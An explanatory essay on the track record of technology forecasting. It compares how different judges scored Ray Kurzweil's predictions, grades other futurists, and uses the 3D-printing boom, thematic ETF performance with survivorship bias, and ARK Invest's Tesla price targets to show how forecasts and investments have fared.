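### Marks from 94% to 7%

Kurzweil marked his own predictions for 2009 twice. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of them looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, reported the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). By October Kurzweil had expanded the list to 147 and marked 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that his admirers quote. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, presented that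 figure as his record since the 1990s, although it covers one book's predictions for one year.

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong split Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. A second group rated them through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earn points. Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned ratings and 24 of them rated every statement, for a total of 3,078 judgements. According to Slashdot, a technology news site, the ratings were 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

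Luu used the list of Kurzweil's predictions that was on Wikipedia when Diamandis cited it to support the 86% figure. He marked each prediction as written and found that 4 of the 59 he could rate were correct.

| Marker | Predictions | Items | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | for 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | for 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's own volunteers, 2013 | for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
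| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | for 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's panel, 2020 | for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia's list, 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

The "right" column includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true". The first four rows all score the same part of the same book, yet they range from 94% to 30%, so a score can depend more on who marks the predictions than on the predictions themselves. The drop between Armstrong's two exercises is more informative because the method barely changed, and it is what one would expect from a forecaster who slightly overestimates growth rates.

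Armstrong, the most generous of the 2013 markers, called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. Other futurists who mark themselves get similar figures. Andy Hines reports in *More on technological forecasting accuracy* that he rated his own 1990s forecasts 66% correct and 22% essentially correct. Another futurist gave himself five out of ten, but most readers on the forum Hacker News gave him zero or one.

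### Five predictions and why the marks differ

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translate speech during a conversation. He defends this by pointing to phone apps that appeared in the second half of 2009, such as Jibbigo's Spanish–English translator, and says that "commonly" did not mean everywhere. Luu marked a similar item on the Wikipedia list as wrong because machine translation of speech was close to hopeless in 2010. They hardly disagree about the facts, but the prediction was vague. A criterion such as "one in ten international calls" would have settled whether it came true.

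Partial credit accounts for another part of the gap. Kurzweil predicted in the book that people in 2009 would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He counted the phone, camera, music player and headset in a person's pockets and the computer and printer on the desk, reached nearly a dozen, and marked himself essentially correct. He expected chips with several processors to raise the total soon. Rennie asked how many people carried that many devices, and how many of the devices were connected to each other.

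A third prediction combined a safe claim, that personal computers would come in many shapes and sizes, with a bold one, that people would commonly have them embedded in clothing and jewelry. Rennie accepted the first claim. Kurzweil accepted both, citing music players clipped to blouses and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, though a computer carried in a pocket isn't embedded in clothing. Luu's list had a related item about computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. He found only the book-sized ones in use and marked the whole item wrong, because the prediction joined the four sizes with "and".

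Splitting such sentences creates the opposite problem. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long journeys, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true. The wrong forecast about highways earned half marks because nothing had happened on local roads. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), Armstrong later told the volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, so safe statements counted as much as daring ones. Luu noticed that the few items he had marked correct were mostly safe too. They included predictions that the world economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants, which were already spreading slowly in 1999, would be in wide use by 2019.

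A prediction is marked only if it is on the chosen list. One of the boldest predictions in the 1999 book is that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019. In the United States it was 78.9, according to *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019*. The miss doesn't affect Kurzweil's score of 86%, which covers only predictions for 2009, or Luu's score of 7%, which is based on a Wikipedia list that left it out. But that list also omitted one of Kurzweil's best hits, a prediction in his 1990 book that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

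### How far the judges agreed

Judges rated the statements from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and the standard deviation of the ratings measures how much they disagreed. It is 0 when everyone gives the same rating, 1.4 when the ratings spread evenly over the scale, and 2 when half the judges say true and half say false. The average standard deviation across the 2019 statements was 0.97, which Armstrong described as a medium tendency to agree. The judges were unanimous on only five of the 105 statements, several of them about virtual reality, and rated all five false.

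*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* also lists the statements that divided the judges most. The largest standard deviation, 1.7, was for a claim that computers would be so widespread that a student without one would rarely have a problem. The next largest, 1.6, was for the claim that electronic memory had fully replaced rotating disks, where the judges may have differed over the word "fully". More than 46% of the judges could not decide on the claim that scientists now fully recognized that the brain has many specialized regions, probably because anatomists had known this long before 1999 and it was hard to see what the claim predicted.

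Luu objects that the 12% "true" figure is a share of all the ratings, not of the predictions. He averaged the ratings for each statement and found that only 3 of the 105, about 3%, were close enough to 1 to count as true. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had used the pooled figures to place Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", which Luu calls rounding up.

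His criticism is only partly fair. The volunteers supplied 86% of all the ratings they could have given, so missing ratings cannot have distorted the pooled share by much. Averaging also pulls every statement toward the middle of the scale. If 80% of the judges say true and 20% say false, the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Only 32 statements, or 30%, come out as clearly false this way, although 52% of the individual ratings were "false". The pooled figures show how an average judge rated an average statement, while Luu's show where the judges were nearly unanimous. By both measures, far more of the list was rated false than true.

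The judges' leanings may also have affected their marks. Most of the judges came from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and Luu doubts that votes from such a forum deserve much trust. One reader commenting on the 2013 results suggested that judges might not know how widely the newest products had spread, while Kurzweil might overestimate it, but nobody tested this.

A more basic limit on any panel's assessment is that Kurzweil gave almost no probabilities, so his list has no Brier score, and there is no agreed baseline to compare it with. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was much better than chance, and readers immediately asked what chance would be. One reader remembered marking the predictions he believed in the margins of the book in high school, and offered to look for his copy. A few dozen copies marked this way would have made a good baseline.

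### Right but late

Kurzweil argues that being a few years late should count as being right, because his critics usually say he is wrong by decades or more. He has already said that if a computer passes the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029, his best-known predicted date, he would still be vindicated. The argument works well for one prediction, that a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest machine was about eight times slower, a gap of only three doublings, and IBM expected to start up a machine with the predicted speed in 2012.

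Calling Kurzweil's predictions late could mean that everything arrives ten years after his date, or that everything takes twice as long as he expected. Either way, his 2009 predictions should have come true by 2019, and some people on futurist forums thought they mostly had. But in 2022 Luu found that cables were still far from disappearing, and that powered exoskeletons, which were supposed to let paralyzed people walk by the early 2000s, were still not in meaningful use.

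The two versions give different deadlines for the 2019 list, 2029 and 2039, so December 2026 is too early for a final mark, though it is already possible to see which predictions have progressed.

| Prediction for 2019 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People deal with computers by speech and gesture instead of keyboards, through assistants with chosen personalities | Largely true of the assistants; people still type |
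| People begin to have deep relationships with artificial personalities, and some want rights for them | True |
| Most computing runs neural networks and genetic algorithms | Very probably true of neural networks; false of genetic algorithms |
| Computers make their own art and music in all fields | Largely true |
| Virtual reality includes fully convincing touch | False |
| Carbon nanotubes are the dominant material for computing | False |
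| Computers do most of the driving | False |
| Life expectancy exceeds 100 | False |

The upper half of the table is software, and in 2019 most judges would have marked much of it false. The lower half needs new materials, machines in the physical world or advances in medicine. In 2020, a reader who had graded Kurzweil's 2010 predictions commented under *Assessing Kurzweil* that the errors were mostly about hardware and biology and that the software forecasts were much better. Events since then have strengthened that view. Armstrong found no dominant statistical pattern in the 2019 ratings, but most of the software predictions had not yet come true.

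This result is odd because Kurzweil's method rests on data about hardware. His forecasts of speed, such as the one about the supercomputer, held up fairly well, but his forecasts about components did not. He expected that by 2019 flat silicon chips would stop shrinking and nanotube circuits would replace them. Chipmakers now stack some chips in layers, as he predicted, but still make them from silicon.

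Kurzweil was partly right about software, but for the wrong reason. In a 2001 essay, he wrote that the most promising route to machine intelligence was to scan the human brain and copy its design, but the systems that fulfilled his predictions did not come from brain scans. He also wrote that computers would be able to read with understanding by the 2010s and could then work through the world's books and magazines. That is a fair description of how companies later trained language models, and his date was only a few years early.

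A prediction can also come true late by luck. Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely. Both predictions came true in spring 2020, when the pandemic closed schools and offices, and stopped being true when those reopened. Armstrong had told his judges to rate the predictions against 2019 and ignore the lockdowns. Without that instruction, Kurzweil's score would have been higher for reasons unrelated to his law of accelerating returns.

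### A lifespan date that keeps moving

Kurzweil's forecast about aging is the best test of "right but late", because he has repeated it for 25 years. He predicts when we will reach what is now called longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. In 2001 he expected to reach it within ten years, and by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. In October 2025, according to MIT News, he said roughly 2032, and Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever* (2026) repeats that date. Ynetnews also reports the forecast and notes that it isn't his first ambitious target.

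Between 2001 and 2016 the forecast date slipped by 18 years, so the remaining wait grew by three years. In the nine years since, the date has slipped by only three years, and the wait has shrunk from thirteen years to about six. That makes this forecast a little better than Musk's, in which the car was nearly always a year away.

Anyone could have found the problems in the calculation behind the first date at the time. Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year. If that gain doubled in a decade, the pace he claimed for technical progress generally, it would reach a full year by 2011. But Luu found that the real gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, where much of the improvement came from poorer countries catching up. Starting from the American figure and doubling every decade, the gain would have reached a full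 year around 2024. Instead, American life expectancy fell for several years in the 2010s. Kurzweil could have plotted life expectancy since 1950 and seen roughly a straight line, which meant that the yearly gain was not growing.

Kurzweil later argued that biology had become an information technology. He said that the amount of genetic data had doubled, and the cost of reading DNA had halved, every year since 1990. Both trends were real. But cheap DNA sequencing is still a long way from a treatment that slows aging, and doctors would then need years to test the treatment because people age slowly.

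### Other futurists, and people who did better

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Kurzweil's 1999 book among its five case studies of AI forecasting. Luu compared Kurzweil with other futurists. To avoid picking people whose records he already knew, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded the predictions of those who had made enough old ones.

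These futurists all did badly. Luu marked 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions correct in the part of *Visions* (1997) that Luu read, or 6% with more generous marking. The business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10% right in *Futurewise* (1998). Few predictions by the engineer Buckminster Fuller, the physicist Gerard O'Neill and the designer Jacque Fresco had come due, and Luu found none of those correct. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* and John Naisbitt's *Megatrends* were mostly too vague to score, although Luu thought Naisbitt was better than most on the general direction of things.

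Many of these futurists made similar errors because they took one big idea, often exponential growth, and applied it to subjects they knew only superficially. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but he concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. He misjudged how people would respond to cheaper lines, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread. Luu also found that poor forecasters rarely examined their own misses. A quick look at famous pessimists turned up the same habits. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "the 1970s and 1980s".

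Luu then looked for people with good records. In 2004 Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon and later Google, published nine predictions about computing. Luu scored them at 4.5 out of 9 as written, and at 7 or 8 with credit for getting the direction right. Yegge thought readers had been too generous to him. Microsoft's internal memos of the 1990s, including Bill Gates's *The Internet Tidal Wave*, gave too few dates for Luu to score them, but he judged their picture of the future remarkably accurate. One correct prediction was that the web browser would become a platform for other software and so threaten Windows. Luu also includes the economist Bryan Caplan, who has won all 23 of his reported bets, mostly by betting against rash claims.

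Luu thinks Yegge and the Microsoft executives predicted well because they knew their fields in depth. He says the evidence is weak because he chose these people from memory, and people remember forecasters who turned out to be right. He thinks this bias affects Yegge less, since Yegge kept being accurate after Luu first noticed him. The comparison with Kurzweil is also somewhat uneven, because Yegge was mostly predicting five to ten years ahead in his own industry, while Kurzweil's 2019 list covered nearly everything, twenty years ahead. Luu was the only judge in both cases.

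Knowledge of the field isn't enough to make accurate predictions. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Gates and had equally good information, said there was no chance that the iPhone would win significant market share. Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists for his book. The car executives who promised driverless cars by 2020 had engineering departments to ask. Measuring how much expertise helps would require marking all the predictions made by everyone who had it in, say, 1995, including people who are now forgotten.

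## Counting the failures along with the successes: 3D printing and thematic funds

Nobody kept a full list of the experts of 1995 and their predictions, but stock market records come close to a full list of investments. Exchanges record the daily price of every listed company and fund, including those that later collapse or close, so a researcher can return to any year and count everything that investors could have bought. Investment results also depend on more than the forecast, because an investor who correctly expects a technology to spread can still lose money by paying too much or backing the wrong company. This happened to people who bought shares in 3D-printing companies, and it happens regularly to people who buy funds built around a technology theme.

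### The 3D-printing boom of 2011 to 2014

A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital file, usually in plastic or metal. Engineers had used these machines to make prototypes since the 1980s. After an important patent expired in 2009, small companies began selling simple versions for one or two thousand dollars, and people started to talk about a printer in every home.

The grandest predictions about 3D printing gave no year or level of use, so nobody can prove them wrong. *The Economist* ran a special report on a third industrial revolution in April 2012, and Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, published *Makers: The New Industrial Revolution* that autumn. President Obama told Congress in February 2013 that 3D printing could transform how we make almost everything.

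In May 2013 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that 3D printing could have an economic impact of $230 billion to $550 billion a year by 2025, with the largest part, $100 billion to $300 billion, coming from consumers. The industry's revenue in 2025 was $24.2 billion, according to ASTM (2026), a standards organization that now helps publish the *Wohlers Report*, the industry's main yearly survey. McKinsey's measure of impact is broader than revenue because it also counts what buyers would save. But to reach even the low end of the range, printing would have to be worth almost ten times what customers paid for it.

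Forecasts in the *Wohlers Report* are unusually easy to check because the same consultancy, Wohlers Associates, also counted 3D printing revenue.

| Edition | Forecast of industry revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $3.7 billion in 2015 | $5.2 billion |
| 2012 | $6.5 billion in 2019 | $11.9 billion |
| 2013 | $6.0 billion in 2017 | $7.3 billion |
| 2013 | $10.8 billion in 2021 | $15.2 billion |
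| 2014 | $12.8 billion in 2018 | $9.8 billion |
| 2014 | $21 billion in 2020 | $12.8 billion |

The first four forecasts were too low and the last two too high. In between, revenue grew 35% in 2013. The 2014 edition assumed growth of about 32% a year for the next seven years, but actual growth was 23%, and revenue passed $21 billion in 2024, four years later than forecast. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall in 2020, but revenue in 2018 was already nearly a quarter below forecast. Wohlers Associates' forecasts were usually within a factor of two of actual revenue, and they were most optimistic just after the boom peaked.

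Some people doubted the boom at the time. In January 2012 the journalist Christopher Mims wrote in *Technology Review* that 3D printing would disappoint, as virtual reality had, because making most goods is far more complicated than depositing plastic. Eighteen months later he wrote in *Quartz* that the technology would take off in 2014, when more patents expired. Terry Gou, who ran the iPhone assembler Foxconn, called 3D printing a gimmick in June 2013 and said it didn't suit mass production. The research firm Gartner gave the most useful warning in August 2014, when it put mainstream consumer use five to ten years away and expected businesses to adopt the machines sooner. Yet two months later it forecast that shipments of 3D printers would double every year and pass 2.3 million in 2018. The actual figure was well under a million.

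### An industry grows and its leaders shrink

The two leading listed 3D printing companies were 3D Systems and Stratasys. Adjusted for a later share split, 3D Systems shares rose from about $10 at the start of 2012 to about $96 in January 2014, when Stratasys shares reached about $136. By the end of 2015 they had fallen to about $9 and $23, and in late 2025 they traded at around $2 and $10. The industry's yearly revenue grew almost eightfold from 2013 to 2025.

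The share price can fall while the industry grows because it depends on several things at once:

price per share = industry revenue × company's share of it × price investors pay per dollar of sales ÷ number of shares

From the peak of 3D Systems' stock to the end of 2024, when it traded at about $3.30, industry revenue rose about sevenfold. But the company's sales fell from $513 million to $440 million, reducing its share of industry revenue from 17% to 2%. Investors had been paying about $19 for each dollar of its yearly sales and now paid about $1. The company also had about 30% more shares. Someone who forecast the industry's growth perfectly and bought the stock at its peak would still have lost about 97% of their money.

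The price investors paid was the main cause of their losses. At the peak, 3D Systems and Stratasys were together worth about $16 billion, five times the yearly revenue of the whole industry. To justify that valuation, the two companies would have had to keep their market positions while the industry grew very quickly for many years.

Stratasys also paid a high price for the idea that every home would have a 3D printer. In June 2013 it agreed to buy MakerBot, a Brooklyn company that had sold about 22,000 desktop printers in four years, for $403 million in shares, plus up to $201 million more if the business did well. Stratasys wrote off about $100 million of that value in late 2014 and more in 2015, when MakerBot closed its shops and cut a fifth of its staff. 3D Systems gave up its own home printer, the Cube, in December 2015. Stratasys merged MakerBot with a Dutch rival in 2022 and kept less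 than half of the combined company.

The growth came mostly from businesses. Companies that print parts for other companies took in $11.7 billion in 2025, 15.5% more than the year before, according to 3D Printing Industry, and the rest of the industry grew by about 7%. ASTM puts printing services at 48% of revenue, machines and their servicing at 26%, materials at 20% and software at 6%. Defense brings in the most money, followed by aerospace, medicine and research, according to 3Dnatives (2026). GE met one industrial goal from the boom years nearly on time. It planned to make more than 100,000 printed parts for jet engines by 2020, and shipped its 100,000th printed fuel nozzle in 2021.

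Home 3D printers did eventually find a market, though one far smaller than a printer in every home. The Chinese company Bambu Lab, which sold its first printer in 2022, forecasts revenue of more than €1 billion, according to Formnext's *Uneven growth in a maturing industry*. The company did not exist during the boom, so nobody could have bought its shares in 2013.

### Funds that hold a whole theme

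An investor who believed in 3D printing but could not tell which company would win could instead buy a fund. In July 2016 the investment firm ARK Invest opened one that spread money over dozens of 3D-printing companies. Such a fund protects its holders from picking the wrong company, but they can still pay too much for the whole group.

Thematic funds, which buy shares connected by an idea about the future, existed long before this one. Morningstar's *Global Thematic Funds Landscape* (2022) cites the Missiles-Rockets-Jets & Automation Fund as an early example. The Steadman Oceanographic Fund invested in companies that hoped to farm and build communities under the sea. The Daily Upside describes a fund with this theme that lasted about 40 years and lost money until its shares were worth less than a penny. The article's happier example is Pictet's water fund, which started in 2000 and still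 exists.

Most American thematic funds are now exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF holds a basket of shares, and investors trade pieces of the basket on a stock exchange all day, like a company's shares. When demand pushes the ETF's price above the value of its basket, the fund issues new pieces until the two match, and when demand is weak it takes pieces back. Most ETFs copy an index, a published list of shares with fixed rules for how much of each to hold. The first American ETF, launched in 1993, copies the S&P 500 index of large companies and charges very low fees.

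To judge a fund fairly, we have to compare it with what its risks would normally have earned. A fund can beat a rising market simply by holding shares that swing more than the market, and it will do worse when the market falls. Economists measure such habits by regression:

fund return − safe rate = α + *b* × (market return − safe rate) + *s* × SMB + *h* × HML + *m* × UMD + error

SMB is how much small companies beat large ones that month, HML is how much cheap shares beat expensive ones, and UMD is how much recent winners beat recent losers. The coefficients measure how strongly the fund follows each pattern. Alpha (α), the return left over, is the risk-adjusted return. Suppose cash earns 2%, the market earns 10%, and a fund swings 1.2 times as much as the market and follows none of the other patterns. It should earn 2 + 1.2 × 8 = 11.6%. If it earns 9%, its alpha is −2.6%, even though its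 investors made money.

### What happens after the launch

Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space*, applied this test to nearly every American ETF that held US shares and tracked an index between 1993 and 2019. Their 1,007 funds, including those that closed, consist of 508 broad-based funds, which follow wide indexes, and 499 specialized ones. Of the specialized funds, 404 covered a single sector or industry and 95 a theme such as clean energy. For each month from 2000 on, the researchers combined all the specialized funds then trading into one portfolio, weighted by fund size, and did the same for the broad-based funds. A fund that later closed therefore still counts for the months it traded.

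| Alpha per year, after fees | All funds | First five years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad-based | −0.24% | −1.56% | −0.36% |
| Specialized | −3.24% | −5.88% | −1.44% |

Only the first two figures for specialized funds differ from zero by more than chance would explain. A specialized fund's monthly shortfalls over its first five years add up to about 30%. The shortfall is measured against what the fund should have earned for its risks, so it doesn't mean that $100 became $70. Before adjusting for risk, new specialized funds earned about the same as cash, while new broad funds beat cash by around 0.3% a month.

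The result depends somewhat on the formula. With newer versions that also account for how profitable companies are and how fast they expand, the alpha of all specialized funds shrinks to about −1.5% a year, which could be due to chance. Specialized funds hold many fast-growing companies that aren't yet profitable, and such companies did badly in general. For the first five years, however, the newer versions still give an alpha of about −4% a year. The sample is mostly sector funds, but Ben-David and colleagues found that thematic funds lagged when tested on their own.

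They explain the pattern by when funds open. Companies that sell funds look for themes that people are already excited about, and people get excited about shares that have gone up. A company can bring a fund to market in as little as 75 days, but that is usually too slow to catch the rise. In the two years before a launch, the shares that went into specialized funds beat the market by about 1% a month. They received more news coverage than other shares, and it was more favorable. They cost about $30 per dollar of the companies' yearly sales, against $9 for shares in the broad funds. Within a year of launch, the shares had become cheaper relative to the companies' assets, the coverage had cooled, and stock analysts, who had been raising their profit forecasts for these companies, had begun to cut them.

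The most convincing evidence comes from comparing specialized funds with each other. Ben-David and colleagues split them by how well the stocks in them had done before launch. Funds built on the biggest winners then lost 0.57% a month, while the others lost nothing. A cause unrelated to price, such as poor management, would not readily explain why the losses followed the earlier gains so closely. A similar split by news coverage gave a smaller difference, 0.48% against 0.36%.

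They also tested several other explanations:

- Higher fees could explain only a little, since specialized funds cost about 0.15% a year more than broad ones, and the indexes they copy, which charge nothing, did just as badly.
- Investors might accept a loss as the price of insurance against some other risk. But shares that moved opposite to the specialized funds did not earn extra, as they should have if investors were paying to avoid that risk.
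- People might hold these funds because they approve of the theme. They would then stay after bad results, and they left faster than investors in broad funds did.
- Selling by disappointed investors could have pushed prices down, but by at most 2.7% over five years.
- Hedge funds sometimes bet against sector funds to offset other positions, yet even funds whose shares nobody could borrow for such bets did badly.

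The remaining explanation is that buyers expected past gains to continue. Some of the evidence is indirect, because nobody asked the buyers. Institutions such as pension funds owned about 40% of new specialized funds and 44% of new broad ones, which is a small difference. The pattern was clearer on Robinhood, a share-trading app popular with amateurs, where the number of users holding the shares that would go into a specialized fund peaked just before the fund launched.

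These buyers were extrapolators who never wrote down a forecast. ARK's 3D-printing fund is an exception to the usual timing because it opened more than two years after 3D-printing stocks had crashed. But fund companies still follow the crowd. MarketWatch's *AI fever ignites a boom in thematic ETFs* (2026) reports that in October 2026, after large gains in AI shares, they were rapidly launching robotics and space funds.

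### Counting the closed funds

Fund companies close funds that attract too little money to cover their costs, and most of these funds have performed badly. By the end of 2019, 30% of the specialized funds in the Ben-David study had closed, compared with 17% of the broad ones. Someone who looks only at the funds on sale today will miss the closed ones.

Suppose a company launches five funds and an investor puts $100 in each. Over the next five years, $100 in the market index grows to $150.

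| Fund | $100 becomes | Still open? |
|---|---|---|
| A | $190 | yes |
| B | $160 | yes |
| C | $130 | yes |
| D | $70 | closed |
| E | $50 | closed |
| **Average of open funds** | **$160** | |
| **Average of all funds** | **$120** | |

The company can truthfully advertise that its funds returned 60% on average and that two out of three beat the market. But an investor who bought all five earned 20%, and only two of the five beat the market.

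Researchers can also leave out the failures. Brightman, Li and Liu (2015) found that ETFs earned roughly what the market did after launch, but they included only funds that had survived for three years. Ben-David and colleagues repeated the work, got a different result, and named that rule as one of the reasons. They also used a different statistical method and data that covered more years and more specialized funds, so survivorship bias does not explain the whole difference.

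Morningstar, a company that rates funds, publishes figures on how many thematic funds around the world stay open and beat an index of global shares. Its *Global Thematic Fund Landscape* (2020) found that 45% of the funds that existed before 2010 were still open a decade later, and that one in four of these had beaten the index. Someone choosing a fund in 2010, without knowing which would survive, therefore had only about a one in nine chance of picking one that survived and beat the index.

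The success rate of thematic funds also depends on the period measured. The 2022 edition of Morningstar's report on thematic funds found that more than half beat the index in the three years to the end of 2021, when technology shares boomed. Over the fifteen years to the same date, about one in ten did, and more than three-quarters closed. Morningstar's *Global Thematic Funds Landscape 2024* (2024) found that 9% survived and outperformed over the fifteen years to mid-2024, while 60% closed. In Europe, only 5% succeeded and 68% closed, according to Investment Officer. The latest edition, *Global Thematic Fund Landscape 2025* (Lamont, 2025), again puts the odds of success over longer periods below 10%.

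This is a harsher measure than an average return, because a fund that beat the index for ten years and then closed counts as a failure, and a tiny fund counts as much as a huge one. It doesn't measure how much money people lost, but it does show how likely a fund is, on the day someone buys it, to still exist and be ahead of the index once its theme has had time to work out.

New funds keep replacing those that close. Lamont counted 3,198 thematic funds in September 2025, the most ever. The money in thematic funds grew by 175% between 2020 and 2021, then shrank by 45% over the next two years. He reports that Morningstar has dropped "post-corona" from its list of themes because it no longer sees a lasting trend there.

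### ARK Invest's targets for Tesla

ARK Invest, founded by Cathie Wood in 2014, is the best-known thematic investor. The Ben-David study doesn't cover its main funds because ARK's staff choose the shares instead of copying an index. Unlike most investors, ARK publishes dated price targets for Tesla and the model behind them, so anyone can check the forecasts.

The model is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. *ARK's Expected Value For Tesla In 2026* (Keeney, 2022) used a million runs and 38 inputs, including how fast Tesla could expand production and the year it would launch robotaxis. The average result was the price target. ARK thought Tesla had a 25% chance of ending at or below the bear-case price and a 25% chance of reaching or exceeding the bull-case price.

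Tesla has split its shares twice, five for one in 2020 and three for one in 2022, so the older targets need converting.

| Published | For | Target then | In today's shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | 2023 | $4,000 | $267 | Passed in January 2021; about $200 in February 2023 |
| Early 2020 | 2024 | $7,000 | $467 | Passed briefly in December 2024; ended the year at $404 |
| March 2021 | 2025 | $3,000 | $1,000 | Missed; ended the year at about $450 |
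| April 2022 | 2026 | $4,600 | $1,533 | Needed the price to more than triple during 2026 |
| April 2023 | 2027 | $2,000 | $2,000 | Not yet due |
| June 2024 | 2029 | $2,600 | $2,600 | Not yet due |

The first target made ARK famous. Most of Wall Street thought it absurd, and Tesla reached it two years early. Fortune (2024) credits Wood and her team with a record of prescient calls, and this one deserves the credit, though it is less clear that it was a precise forecast. In August 2018 Wood described $4,000 as the top of a range that began at $700, and five years after the original call the shares were below the target again. Whether the first two targets count as hits depends on whether the price had to stay at them or only reach them, which ARK never specified.

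ARK's 2021 target is a clear miss under any rule. IFA Magazine's *Ark Invest sees Tesla shares at $3,000 by 2025* gives the bear case as $1,500, or $500 in today's shares, and Tesla finished below that too. In March 2021, Tully pointed out in *TSLA at $3,000?* that the target would make Tesla the most valuable company on Earth. CleanTechnica, which usually favors electric cars, doubted the assumptions about sales, cash and robotaxis in *Diving Into Ark Invest's Tesla 2025 Analysis* (2021). ARK's example of a bear case had Tesla selling 5 million cars in 2025 and the bull case had 10 million, but Tesla sold 1.64 million.

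The 2022 model extended the same growth to 10 million cars in 2026, even in its bear example. This was partly because it assumed that costs would keep falling as production rose, a pattern known as Wright's law, and partly because it let production grow by 50% to 100% a year in typical runs. Tesla's sales fell in 2024 and 2025. In June 2024, just after a quarter when production had dropped, ARK was still assuming growth of 45% a year through 2029, as Fortune noted.

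ARK did better at predicting when robotaxis would launch. Its 2021 model gave Tesla a 50% chance of full autonomy by 2025, up from 30% a year earlier. In 2022 ARK assumed a robotaxi launch in 2024 as its midpoint and 2026 as a pessimistic date. Tesla launched in mid-2025 with staff aboard and in early 2026 without. Both dates fell within that range, so ARK's forecasts were much better than Musk's. But robotaxis supplied 60% of the value in the 2022 target, and a launch with a handful of cars earns almost nothing, so ARK expected the business far too early.

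An investment can also do well when the forecast behind it misses. ARK published a $3,000 target for Tesla in March 2021, and the stock ended 2025 at less than half of that. Someone who bought when the target came out had still doubled their money by then, beating the S&P 500, which gained about 75% before dividends. Someone who bought a year later, at the higher price of $998 before the split, had gained about 35% by the end of 2025, against 56% for the index.

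### Fund returns and investors' returns

ARK's largest fund, ARK Innovation, returned 35.7% in 2019 and 152.5% in 2020. It then lost about 23% in 2021 and 67.0% in 2022, before recovering strongly in 2023 and 2025. Over the ten years to the end of 2025, $100 invested in the fund grew to about $400, or roughly 15% a year, almost exactly the same as the S&P 500 with dividends. Over that period, the fund took far more risk than the index for no extra return.

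Most of the fund's investors did not hold it for the full ten years. They put in about $14.1 billion during 2020 and 2021, after the best returns. Morningstar's *These 15 Funds Cost Investors Billions Over the Past Decade* estimates that the fund's shareholders together lost $5.0 billion over the decade, the fourth-largest loss of any American fund. Shareholders in ARK's genomics fund had the fifth-largest loss, $4.5 billion. That fund more than quadrupled over 2019 and 2020, then lost about 34% in 2021 and 54% in 2022.

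A fund can make money while its investors lose money, because gains and losses in dollars depend on how much is in the fund at the time. Suppose a fund holds $100 and doubles in its first year. The gain attracts new investors, who add $800, bringing the total to $1,000. In the second year the fund loses half its value. Its published two-year return is zero, but investors have put in $900 and have $500 left.

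The usual measure of this is the investor return, a yearly rate that gives more weight to periods when the fund held more money. In 2024 Jeffrey Ptak of Morningstar estimated the five-year investor return for ARK at about −17% a year, while an S&P 500 fund had gained about 15% a year. The Wealth Advisor reported that he called the result one of the largest failures the fund industry had seen.

A gap between the two returns is normal, though rarely so large. *Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026) estimates that American funds of all kinds returned 9.9% a year over the decade to 2025, while their investors earned 8.7%. For ETFs that hold a single sector, the figures were 11.6% and 9.8%. Ptak warns that the gap doesn't prove investors are foolish, since someone who invests part of every paycheck will also show one. The study leaves out funds launched after January 2016. This probably makes the gap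 for specialized funds look smaller than it was, because so much money goes into new funds just after a run-up.

Wood answers criticism of the fund by saying that ARK invests for five years at a time, so a bad year or two proves little. The principle is sound, and it is the reason to judge the Tesla targets only when they fall due. Keeney adds that the model is cautious because it values Tesla as a mature company in the target year, and that a later target date gives a much higher price. But ARK moves the date every year or two, so the largest forecast gains are always a few years away.

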